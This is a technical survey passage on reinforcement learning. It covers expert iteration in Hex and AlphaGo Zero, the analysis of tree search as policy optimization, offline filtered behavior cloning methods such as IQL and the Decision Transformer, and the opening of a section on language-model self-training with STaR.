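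Anthony and colleagues first had to show that a network could imitate a search well. Another group's Atari networks had played far worse than the search they imitated, even after training on 800,000 recorded moves. Anthony and colleagues ran plain tree search on 100,000 positions, with 10,000 simulations per move, and trained two networks on the results. One learned to predict the move the search chose, and the other the share of the search's visits that each move received. Both failed to predict the chosen move about 47 percent of the time, yet the second network was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of games.

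The two networks made about equally many mistakes, so the difference must lie in which mistakes they made. If the search gives two moves 5,100 and 4,900 visits, either is probably fine, but a target that includes only the first treats the second as wrong. Training on each move's share of the visits penalizes the network only lightly for confusing the two, so training can focus on positions where the choice matters.

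Next they added three batches of 100,000 positions from games the network itself had played, which made it 120 points stronger. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, although it evaluated each position once instead of running 10,000 simulations.

So far this was ordinary imitation, limited by the strength of the original search. Putting the network inside the search raised that limit. The guided search won 97 percent of its games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Each guided simulation took twice as long, but giving plain search the extra time would have helped little. With twice as many simulations, plain search won only 56 percent of its games against the original version.

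Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies than REINFORCE, and learned them faster, in five training runs per method. It also improved steadily, with little difference between runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute part of this to the search, which considers several replies to each move and so doesn't tailor its plans to one opponent's habits. They measured time by the number of network evaluations, which leaves out the time spent on random playouts in the search. The best variants added small batches of new expert moves to the existing dataset instead of starting a new one each round, so the expert improved more often.

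Adding a value network to the search improved play further, leaving both expert and apprentice much stronger than after an equally long run without one. Training the network takes more than 100,000 independent games, too many for the slow expert to play, so it learned to predict the results of the apprentice's games, which are quick to play. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat the experts from earlier in training.

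The final program played against MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of a program that had won every Computer Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. MoHex prunes its search with a hand-built theorem prover. The new program won 75.3 percent of games when both programs had 10,000 simulations, and 59.3 percent when MoHex had 100,000. MoHex 2.0, which wasn't available for the test, was roughly 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, so these results don't show that the new program was the best Hex player of its time.

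### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go, using about 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves instead of first learning from human games as earlier versions of AlphaGo had.

A single network gives both a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training runs as follows:

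1. The best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a tree search of 1,600 simulations for every move.
2. For each position, the program stores the shares of visits and the eventual winner.
3. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games, learning to predict both.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one, both with search. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over in step 1.

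The gate in step 4 keeps a bad update from filling the dataset with bad games. A network only as strong as the current one would pass by luck about 2 percent of the time. Anthony and colleagues used no such gate. They saw no need for one in Hex, where the tests would also have taken too much computation compared with the training itself.

AlphaGo Zero's search replaces random playouts with the network's value estimate, and it scores moves by

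$$Q(s,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

where $N$ is the number of simulations so far from that position. There is no separate bonus for untried moves, so a move with a tiny probability can miss out entirely. In the example with A and B, if $c$ is 1 and an untried move counts as worth 0, B gets its first visit only after about 1,800 simulations. AlphaGo Zero would have stopped at 1,600 and told the network to play A every time.

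To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the tree, the position where the search starts. The network's prediction counts for three quarters and the noise for one quarter, with most of the noise falling on a few moves. If the noise raises B's probability from 1 percent to 5 percent, the search first visits B after about 100 simulations. The search can then evaluate B, and it can drop moves the noise raised if they turn out badly. For variety, the program also chooses each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, with probabilities proportional to visit counts. After that, it plays the most visited move.

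After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within 24 hours. Moves from a search that kept improving were better training data than a fixed set of expert moves.

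A larger network trained for 40 days, and a tournament at five seconds per move gave these ratings:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (same method, plus human games and features) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

The bottom row shows that after 29 million games of training to reproduce its own search, the network alone was still 2,130 points behind the network with search. Taken literally, that gap means one win in about 200,000 games. Part of the gap comes from the longer search in the tournament, which allowed five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 in training. But a network of fixed size also can't store the answer to every tactical problem that a search can work out during play. AlphaGo Zero learned *ladders*,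 long forced sequences of captures that human beginners study early, surprisingly late in training. In *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of the method, doubling the simulations during play made even the final model about 200 points stronger.

### What the visit counts optimize

AlphaGo Zero's scoring formula was a heuristic that worked. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem much like the one behind exponential weights. For a position with $K$ moves, the problem is to find new probabilities $y$ that maximize

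$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, y), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c\sqrt{N}}{K + N}$$

The first term is the expected result, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for moving away from the network's policy $\pi$. The slope of this expression with respect to $y(a)$ is

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{\pi(a)}{y(a)}$$

If we replace $y(a)$ with the move's current share of visits, counting one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero, the slope becomes exactly AlphaGo Zero's score. Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which a larger share would most improve the objective, and the shares of visits approach the solution of the problem.

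At the solution the slopes are all equal, which gives

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

where the constant $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The price falls roughly with the square root of the number of simulations, so a short search stays close to the network and a long one relies on its own results. Relative entropy policy search measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction and gets exponential weights instead. Apart from that, the method is close to MPO, with a tree search in the role of the critic.

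The formula also explains why short searches produce poor training targets. In the example with A and B, the exact solution gives B a probability of 94 percent once a single visit has revealed its value of 0.8. But A has about 1,800 visits by then, so B's share is still only 10 percent after 2,000 simulations, and the network would learn that share. Visit counts are also coarse, since after five simulations every share is a multiple of a fifth, and moves that were never visited get a probability of zero.

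Grill and colleagues computed $\bar\pi$ directly and used it for choosing moves, for searching and as the training target. They tested this on a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learns a model of the game instead of being given the rules. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the change helped a lot at 5 simulations per move and only slightly at 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from the better training target.

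If the tree is a kind of critic, a good enough critic might replace it. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari with a regularized policy update and no deep search, and ran about as fast as methods that don't plan. In Atari games, deep search seems to add little that a well-trained network can't provide. The large gains from extra simulations in Go suggest that it adds more there.

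### Learning from two simulations

Even with perfect value estimates, a short search can make a policy worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves worth 0, 0 and 1, which the network plays with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average result of 0.2. A search with two simulations that tests the two most probable moves finds that both are worth 0 and picks one of them, so the average drops to 0. Training on that choice would teach the network to abandon the only good move. Adding noise at the root may help, but it doesn't guarantee improvement and can make an already optimal policy worse.

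Their repair is to choose the candidates at random in a particular way. The program adds an independent random number $g(a)$, drawn from a *Gumbel distribution*, to the logarithm of each move's probability. By a known mathematical result, the move with the highest total is then an exact random draw from the policy, and the top two totals are two draws without repetition. The search evaluates those candidates and picks the one with the highest

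$$g(a) + \ln \pi(a) + \sigma(Q(a))$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. The guarantee follows almost at once. Without the last term, this choice would be an ordinary draw from the policy, with an average result of 0.2. The last term can change the choice only in favor of a move with a higher value. It is important to reuse the same random numbers in both steps, because fresh ones would break the link to the original draw. In the example, the good move is among the two candidates 49 percent of the time, so if $\sigma$ gives values enough weight, the average rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

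For the training target, they give each untested move the policy's average value, then multiply every probability by $e^{\sigma(Q)}$ and rescale, which is another use of exponential weights. The target favors tested moves that did better than average, disfavors those that did worse, and keeps the untested moves in the same proportions to each other.

With a larger budget, the search eliminates candidates in rounds. For 200 simulations, it might start with 16 candidates. Each round would divide a quarter of the total budget equally among the remaining candidates and then drop the worse half, until one is left.

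On a 9 by 9 Go board, MuZero learned nothing useful with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the repaired version learned reliably with 2. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and the repaired version again learned with 2. On the full Go board with 400 simulations, the repaired version did at least as well as the original. So the repair matters when there are few simulations relative to the number of moves. But the proof assumes correct values, and real searches use estimates.

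### When the method works

Hex and Go suit expert iteration unusually well. The program has the exact rules, it can freely return to any position, every game has a winner, and self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. None of these is strictly necessary, but each is hard to replace.

Exact rules matter because the search has to work out where moves lead without playing them. MuZero shows that a learned model can replace the rules. Danihelka and colleagues report that it even learned faster on Go than the version given the rules, though more slowly on chess. But MuZero had plenty of experience from which to learn its model, hundreds of millions of frames in their experiments, and a robot doesn't have that much.

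Chance is harder for tree search to handle than unknown rules. A tree search needs to visit the same positions repeatedly, and dice spread its simulations over too many positions. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls and about 20 moves for each, so two turns lead to some 176,000 positions, which is more than the number of simulations in most searches. A policy network can steer the search away from bad moves but not from unlikely rolls. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) therefore dropped the tree. Its search uses REINFORCE to adjust a temporary copy of the policy network during the simulations, so it can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones. On Hex it was about 65 Elo points stronger than rollouts without a tree and about 20 weaker than tree search. Those gaps grew when each search served as the expert over a whole training run, because every round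 built on the one before. Hex has no dice, so the experiment shows that dropping the tree loses little strength in a game where tree search works, but not how much it would gain in a game where tree search fails.

Tasks with very many possible actions, such as moving a robot arm, cause similar trouble. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) extended MuZero to such tasks by sampling a small set of actions and improving the policy over those. Each search considers only the sampled actions, so the method again depends partly on luck.

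Fast resets are probably the hardest condition to do without. If a game of Go takes about 200 moves, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved some 1.6 trillion simulations. At one second each, they would take about 50,000 years. Lagoudakis and Parr likewise assumed a simulator that can start from any state, and Tesauro and Galperin called the ability to simulate the environment the main requirement of their method. The robot that learned ball-in-a-cup could repeat the whole swing, but without a simulator or a learned model it couldn't return the ball to a point in mid-air and try a different movement from there.

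The lack of a clear winner is a smaller obstacle if there is still a reliable score. Even in Go, human players stop and agree on the result before they have settled every boundary, so AlphaGo Zero trained with stricter scoring rules that a program can apply to any final position. Atari games have points instead of winners, and one game may award single points while another awards thousands, so MuZero divides values by the range it finds during the search. In the bicycle task, Lagoudakis and Parr rewarded progress toward the target because a rider who wobbles at random would almost never reach it. An essay has no trustworthy score, so a search would have nothing to maximize. Theorem proving has an exact test of success but no opponent.

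That last difference matters because self-play adjusts the difficulty automatically. Two random players are equally bad, so one of them wins, and even the first search can find moves that lead to a win. As the program improves, so does its opponent. A task without an opponent has a fixed difficulty, and a beginner may fail every attempt. The pendulum task avoided this problem because even random actions keep the pendulum up for different lengths of time, so rollouts could be used to distinguish good pushes from bad.

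A drawback of self-play is that the program learns to play against copies of itself. *BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) changed the search so that it models the actual opponents' moves, using either their real policies or a learned prediction of them. In Connect Four against fixed opponents, this produced significantly stronger policies than ordinary expert iteration in the same computing time. *BRExIt* used the predictions only to guide the search, which could still override them, because a plan that relies on one opponent's mistakes fails when the prediction is wrong. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which the players' interests are opposed and both can see the full state of the game. In poker, a player can't set up the root of the search tree, because the current position includes the other players' cards.

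## Filtered behavior cloning: select from a fixed dataset

Expert iteration needs a simulator or a learned model, and the methods before it need fresh attempts in every round. In medicine or driving, letting a half-trained policy make those attempts may be too dangerous, but large records of what people or older systems did often exist. *Offline reinforcement learning* learns a policy from such a dataset without collecting new experience. Its simplest form is *behavior cloning*, supervised training to reproduce the recorded actions. Cloning copies bad actions along with good ones, so *filtered behavior cloning* trains on only the trajectories or actions that pass a quality test.

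### Selecting only once

In the three-action task, selecting again from the first 300 attempts would give the same 150 successes, so the success rate would stay at 0.62. The later gains all came from new attempts by the improved policy.

A value-based method gets more out of the same attempts by switching to C at once, but its estimates are unreliable for actions that the data don't contain. Suppose the best recorded action in some state is worth 0.6, and ten unrecorded actions are each worth 0.3. If the network's estimates for those ten have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest estimate will average about 0.76, so the agent will usually prefer one of these worse actions. An agent that could act in the environment would try it, get 0.3 and correct the estimate. With fixed data, the error remains and spreads to the estimated values of earlier states.

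This can ruin an algorithm that works well when it collects its own data. In *Critic Regularized Regression*, Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) trained one such algorithm, the value-based method D4PG, on recordings of a simulated humanoid learning to run. D4PG scored 1, while plain cloning of the same recordings scored 382. Cloning avoids the problem because it imitates only recorded actions. CQL, the value-based method from the comparison with ESPER, reduces the problem by lowering the estimated values of actions absent from the data.

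### Keeping the best tenth

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) defined *percentile behavior cloning* in *Decision Transformer*. The method ranks the dataset's trajectories by return, keeps the best ones until they make up a chosen percentage of all time steps, and clones those. At 100 percent, it is ordinary behavior cloning.

The experiments used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and Atari games. The "medium" datasets contain a million steps by one policy that is about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" datasets contain the attempts an agent stored while training up to that level, so their quality varies much more. A score of 100 matches an expert policy for the robots and a professional player for Atari.

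| Dataset | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.6 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 82.7 | 48.6 |
| Average of eight robot datasets | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 56.1 | 43.5 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 | 267.5 | 211.1 |
| Pong (Atari) | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 106.1 | 111.9 |

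Filtering made little difference on Hopper's medium data, where all the attempts came from the same policy, but more than doubled the score on the mixed data. It hurt performance on Atari, where the datasets had only 500,000 steps and keeping the top tenth left 50,000 for learning both how to interpret the screen and how to play.

The robot averages make filtering look better than it is. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, plain cloning scored 4.3 and cloning only the top tenth scored 40.8. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) reports 36.6 for plain cloning on that task, so most of the gain probably came from a weak baseline. The paper also notes that the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, which generally gives lower scores. On the newer version, CQL's score on Hopper's medium-replay data rose from 48.6 to 95.0.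 Its average over nine robot datasets was 77.6, slightly ahead of 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 74.0 for cloning the top tenth.

The cutoff is hard to choose. The best value was 10 percent for Hopper's mixed data and 100 percent for Breakout, and Chen, Lu and colleagues note that one can find it only by testing the resulting policies in the environment. They therefore used percentile cloning to understand their own method and did not propose it for practical use.

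Cloning the best trajectories has a clear advantage when rewards come late. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key, pass through an empty room and then open a door in a third room, with a reward only at the end. Random actions succeeded 3.1 percent of the time, or about 31 times in 1,000 attempts. Cloning only those successes gave a policy that succeeded 69.9 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for CQL. With 10,000 attempts, cloning reached 95.1 percent and CQL 13.3 percent. CQL has to pass the value of the reward back through estimates for many intermediate states, while filtering uses only the final result.

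### Selecting at run time

Return-conditioned policies like the Decision Transformer postpone selection until run time, when a user asks for a high return. The Decision Transformer trains on the whole dataset. It takes as input the recent states and actions, with the *return-to-go*, the total reward still to come, inserted before each state. At run time, the return-to-go starts at the return the user asked for, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives.

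If the network fits the data perfectly and looks only at the current state, Bayes' rule gives its choice for a target return $R$:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data. If returns are 0 or 1 and the target is 1, the fraction becomes $Q(s,a)/V(s)$, which is success conditioning. So a target return favors the same actions as a filter, and is just as vulnerable to lucky attempts. But with a target return, the network also learns from attempts with low returns. A poor game of Breakout still shows how the ball bounces, which may explain why the Decision Transformer did so much better on Atari than cloning only the top tenth.

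The target only partly explains the Decision Transformer's success. With a target but no history beyond the current input, its scores fell to 73.9 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong. Cloning with the usual history but no target scored 138.9 on Breakout and 85.2 on Pong. Chen, Lu and colleagues suggest that the history lets the network recognize which of the many recorded policies it is imitating.

### Two trips through one crossing

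Suppose two drivers travel from a depot to the same customer. One reaches a crossing in 2 minutes and takes another 10 minutes from there. The other reaches the same crossing in 8 minutes and takes another 3. Their trips take 12 and 11 minutes. The best route follows the first driver to the crossing and the second driver from there, which takes 5 minutes, but nobody has driven it.

Filtering whole trajectories keeps the 11-minute trip, so the cloned policy takes 11 minutes. Without the filter, the policy chooses each road half the time and averages 11.5 minutes. Asking a return-conditioned policy for a 5-minute trip doesn't reliably help, because no recorded trip from the depot was that fast.

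A value function finds the route by working backward. With a reward of −1 per minute, the best recorded way to continue from the crossing is worth −3. The quick road to the crossing is therefore worth −2 − 3 = −5, and the slow one −8 − 3 = −11. In general,

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state and the maximum covers only recorded actions. All trajectories that pass through the crossing share its value, so a good ending from one trip raises the value of a good beginning from another. Researchers call this *stitching*.

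In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The datasets for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete routes. On the two medium-maze datasets, Kostrikov and colleagues report scores of 5.4 and 9.8 for behavior cloning on the top tenth of trajectories, 0 on both for the Decision Transformer, and 61.2 and 53.7 for CQL.

### Selecting single actions

Selecting whole trajectories can also confuse easy starts with good play. If half of a set of recorded chess games began with White a queen ahead, the games White won would mostly be those, and a policy trained on them would see few even positions. Comparing actions within the same state avoids this, but it requires a critic. The main methods differ in what the critic estimates and in whether they drop the worse actions or just give them less weight:

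| Method | What the critic estimates | Cutoff or weights |
|---|---|---|
| MARWIL (2018) | average return from a state | weights |
| BAIL (2019) | highest return from a state | cutoff |
| Critic-regularized regression (2020) | value of an action under the current policy | either |
| AWAC (2020) | value of an action under the current policy | weights |
| Implicit Q-learning (2021) | value of an action followed by good recorded actions | weights |

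MARWIL subtracts the critic's estimate from the recorded return and weights each action exponentially by the difference, as advantage-weighted regression did a year later. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, consider MARWIL the first such method of the deep-learning era. The tests of MARWIL included robot soccer and multiplayer battle games.

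*BAIL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) estimates how close each action came to the best possible result from its state. It trains a network to predict returns, but multiplies the squared error by 1,000 whenever the prediction is too low. The network therefore learns to predict values just above the recorded returns, which the paper calls the *upper envelope*. BAIL then clones the quarter of all actions whose returns are the largest fraction of the envelope.

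BAIL had the highest average score on 18 of 22 datasets from simulated walking robots. On one humanoid dataset it scored 3,852, compared with 589 for MARWIL and 543 for plain cloning. MARWIL beat plain cloning on only 13 of the 22, usually by a small margin. This is probably because MARWIL, like advantage-weighted regression, still copies a bad action if the data contain no other action for that state, whereas a cutoff removes it.

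Both methods score an action by the return that actually followed, so they get only one of the drivers' two choices right. At the crossing, they correctly select the 3-minute exit. At the depot, they wrongly select the slow road, because it led to an 11-minute trip and the quick road led to a 12-minute one.

Critic-regularized regression replaces recorded returns with learned values of actions. The critic learns these by adding the reward for one step to the estimated value of the next state, which lets it combine information from different trajectories. An action's advantage is its value minus the average value of several actions drawn from the current policy. The method then either keeps only actions with a positive advantage or weights all actions exponentially by advantage, with weights capped at 20. In the example, a policy that picks each exit half the time takes an average of 6.5 minutes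 from the crossing. The quick road is then worth −8.5 and the slow one −14.5, so the method finds the 5-minute route. *AWAC* (2020), published at about the same time, uses essentially the same method with exponential weights, mainly to prepare a policy for further learning with new attempts.

### Optimistic about actions, not about luck

Training the critic in these two methods still involves actions chosen by the policy, which may not be in the data. Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, uses only recorded ones. Its state value $V(s)$ is the number $m$ that minimizes

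$$\sum_{a} \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < m]\right| \left(Q(s,a) - m\right)^2$$

where the sum covers the recorded actions in that state, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Action values above $m$ get a weight of $\tau$, and those below it get $1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, the result is the average. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the highest value among the recorded actions. Statisticians call this number an *expectile*.

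Suppose that nine of ten drivers at the crossing took the 10-minute exit and one took the 3-minute exit, and that a third road bypasses the crossing and takes 9 minutes in total. Drivers needed 9.3 minutes from the crossing on average, so a trip on the quick road appears to take 11.3 minutes. A method that improves only once on the drivers' average behavior would choose the bypass. With $\tau = 0.9$, the crossing's value corresponds to 6.5 minutes, so the quick road appears to take 8.5 minutes in total, less than the bypass. The actual trip takes 5 minutes, because the policy has also learned to take the 3-minute exit.

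A second network learns $Q(s,a)$ by ordinary regression on the reward plus $V(s')$. This averages over chance events, so a lucky outcome doesn't make an action look good. Finally, IQL clones the recorded actions with weights of $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, where $\beta$ is now a constant that controls how strongly IQL favors better actions.

Kostrikov and colleagues compared these approaches on nine datasets of walking and running robots and six mazes. The average scores were:

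| Method | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all data | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 18.7 |
| AWAC | 50.1 | 18.0 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

A simple filter comes within four points of the best method when the data contain good complete trajectories, as in many of the walking and running tasks, but it falls 40 points short in the mazes. Having a critic isn't enough, though, since AWAC has one and did no better than plain cloning on the robots and hardly better in the mazes.

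These scores also depend heavily on implementation details. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found five changes to IQL's implementation that each lowered its total score by 14 to 17 percent. One was to stop rescaling the rewards, and another was to change the policy's learning rate.

### Cutting or weighting

Wang and colleagues tested both versions of critic-regularized regression, the cutoff and the weights, with the same critic design. The cutoff usually did better on the easier tasks, scoring 860 against 664 at swinging a pole upright on a moving cart. The weights did better on the humanoid running task, scoring 586 against 412. The cutoff kept only 10 to 12 percent of the actions there, which was probably too few to learn to control such a complicated body. A stricter cutoff, which required an action to beat the best of several sampled alternatives,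 kept 2 to 5 percent and scored 226, below plain cloning's 382.

Weights are harder to set than a cutoff. Grigsby and Qi tried nine weighted versions, with different constants and ways of rescaling the advantages. The version that scored highest on a walking task, with 4,509 points, scored lowest on a hopping task, with 26 points compared with 3,622 for the best version. Because no setting worked reliably across tasks, they used a cutoff for the rest of their experiments.

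Grigsby and Qi mainly asked how much bad data such a filter can handle. Their hardest dataset with any expert data mixed 100,000 expert steps with 6.5 million steps by poor policies and a few hundred thousand by decent ones. The critic typically rejected more than half of a dataset, and sometimes 90 percent. When it rejected 90 percent, the policy could learn from only 50 actions in a batch of 500, which made its updates noisy. They therefore trained the critic on all the data but drew the policy's batches mostly from actions with high estimated advantages. With this change, agents matched the best published policies on benchmark tasks even when poor actions outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1.

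Many advantages were also close to zero, so small errors in the critic could change whether an action passed the filter. Sampling by advantage partly solves this too, because it draws borderline actions less often.

### When a critic is worth the trouble

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a bound that explains what a filter gains and loses. For tasks in which the total return is at most 1, the expected loss from cloning, compared with the best policy, is at most about

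$$\frac{(C-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$$

up to logarithmic factors. $H$ is the effective length of the task, $S$ the number of states and $N$ the number of recorded steps. $C$ is 1 if the data come from the best policy and grows as the data cover its behavior less well. A filter can lower $C$ by removing bad trajectories, but it also lowers $N$.

For example, with 100 states, a length of 10 and 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 when $C$ is 1.1. If keeping the best tenth lowers $C$ to 1, the second term rises to 0.1, but the total falls from 0.51 to 0.1. If $C$ was already 1, the same filter raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.1.

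Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect expert data and no further assumptions about the task, no method can do substantially better than cloning in the worst case. But a value-based method can have an advantage if only a few states require precision. For example, a robot crossing a large room can take many paths and has to be accurate only at the doorway. A value-based method can learn from rewards that most actions in the open room are good enough, while cloning trains the policy to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere.

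Value-based methods can also benefit from mistakes in the data. Perfect trajectories contain no examples of how to recover from a mistake, so a policy cloned only from them doesn't learn to do so. If noisy data cover everything the best policy is likely to do, the bound for a cautious value-based method grows with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning, with or without a filter, grows linearly.

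In simulated grasping tasks, cloning expert data succeeded in 14.5 to 33.2 percent of attempts, while CQL succeeded in 85.7 to 92.4 percent after training on an equal amount of data from a noisy expert, including failures. CQL needed careful tuning to achieve this. On expert data, CQL without tuning generally did about as well as cloning or worse. The grasping tests didn't include filtered cloning. On seven Atari games with noisy data, CQL did clearly better than a method that uses a critic to improve once on the recorded policy.

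### A robot arm with little bad data

Most simulated datasets come from agents in training, so they include many failures. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* that recordings from real robots will usually be better, since people don't let expensive machines move at random. They collected about 3,000 trajectories on a real arm with hand-written programs that mostly succeeded, then trained policies for four tasks.

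To check whether the weaker trajectories were holding cloning back, they removed them:

| Task | Share of trajectories kept | Score with filter | Score with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 90% | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Slide a lid | 90% | 0.659 | 0.681 |
| Lift a lid | 90% | 0.784 | 0.823 |
| Pick up and place a lid | 50% | 0.723 | 0.818 |
| Pick up and place a lid | 90% | 0.789 | 0.818 |

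Cloning the whole dataset had a higher average than filtering in every comparison, but the differences were small relative to the variation between attempts. For lifting, the standard deviations were 0.157 and 0.177, and each policy had as few as 12 test attempts. The experiment therefore gives no sign that filtering helped, though it doesn't show that filtering was harmful. On the three easier tasks, about 90 percent of the recorded trajectories already had good scores, so there was little for a filter to remove.

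IQL still beat cloning at sliding, 0.767 to 0.681, and at lifting, 0.880 to 0.823. At picking up and placing the lid, cloning scored 0.818, against 0.750 for the best of the other methods. IQL scored only 0.601 on that task when it learned from recordings of it, but 0.842 when it learned from recordings of sliding and lifting. Cloning scored 0.605 with the same sliding and lifting recordings. Zhou and colleagues observed that IQL learned a better grasp from the sliding data. IQL can use rewards recalculated for the new task to evaluate the recorded actions, while plain cloning doesn't use rewards.

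### Filters in front of critics, and new attempts

Methods increasingly combine filtering with value-based learning. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drops every trajectory whose average reward is below the dataset's mean and trains IQL and two other value-based methods on the rest. It reports better results than training on all the data when the datasets mix random, mediocre and expert behavior from simulated robots. Trajectory filtering suits these datasets because they contain complete expert trajectories. In the drivers' example, a filter that dropped the 12-minute trip would also remove the only record of the quick road, so no critic could then find the 5-minute route. Critic-regularized regression avoids this by training the critic on all the data and filtering only the actions that the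 policy imitates.

A filter cannot add actions that are missing from the data, so further improvement requires collecting new attempts. Kumar and colleagues suggest cloning first, recording the cloned policy's attempts, and then applying a value-based method to those recordings. Kostrikov and colleagues tested continued learning in simulation, and IQL's average score in the six mazes rose from 61.7 to 79.0 after a million further steps. AWAC started at or near zero in the four larger mazes and stayed there, probably because it had almost no successes to imitate.

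Physical Intelligence applied the idea to real robots in November 2025 with a policy called π\*0.6, which learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A critic labels each recorded action as better or worse than expected, and the policy trains on both kinds with their labels. At run time, the policy receives the "better" label as an input, much as a Decision Transformer receives a high target return. But the label comes from the critic's estimate for a single action, so a good action in a failed attempt can still be labeled "better".

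## The same loop in language-model self-training

A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A trajectory is one complete answer to a prompt. Its return is usually a single score at the end, such as 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The refit is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples. A developer who can sample from a model, score its answers and fine-tune it can therefore run the whole loop.

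### What text makes easier, and what it makes harder

A language model's biggest advantage is its starting policy. A program that drew tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts. A model trained on large amounts of text already gets some answers right before self-training begins, and it doesn't need many. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with a model that solved fewer than 1 percent of two-digit additions, and that was enough for self-training to improve it. The method failed with GPT-2, an older and weaker model.

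Deterministic transitions also help, because no luck in the environment can make a bad answer look good. Resetting takes almost no effort either. The robot that learned ball-in-a-cup had to repeat the whole swing for every attempt, while a language model can answer the same prompt 96 times in parallel. Comparing answers to the same prompt also means that every attempt has the same starting point, unlike recorded chess games in which one side starts a queen ahead and can win despite playing badly.

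The main difficulty is that one score has to cover a long sequence of decisions. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the mathematics solutions in one of that model's training sets averaged about 6,100 tokens. Suppose 30 percent of a model's solutions include a pointless detour that lowers the chance of a right answer from 50 to 40 percent. About 26 percent of the correct solutions would still include the detour, so one round of imitating them would hardly reduce it. If the detour wasted time without affecting the answer, imitation wouldn't reduce it at all.

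A critic that scored each step could in principle fix this, but *DeepSeek-R1* points out that training one is hard for long solutions. The model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so an unfinished solution gives little indication of whether the final answer will be right.

### STaR: one attempt, then a hint

Zelikman and colleagues wanted a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Few datasets contain such reasoning, but many contain questions with answers. STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", uses those answers as the checker:

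1. Show the model a few worked examples and have it write one solution to each training problem.
2. For each problem it got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have it try again.
3. Keep the solutions that end in the correct answer, and delete the hints from their prompts.
4. Fine-tune the original model on these solutions, then use the result in the next round.

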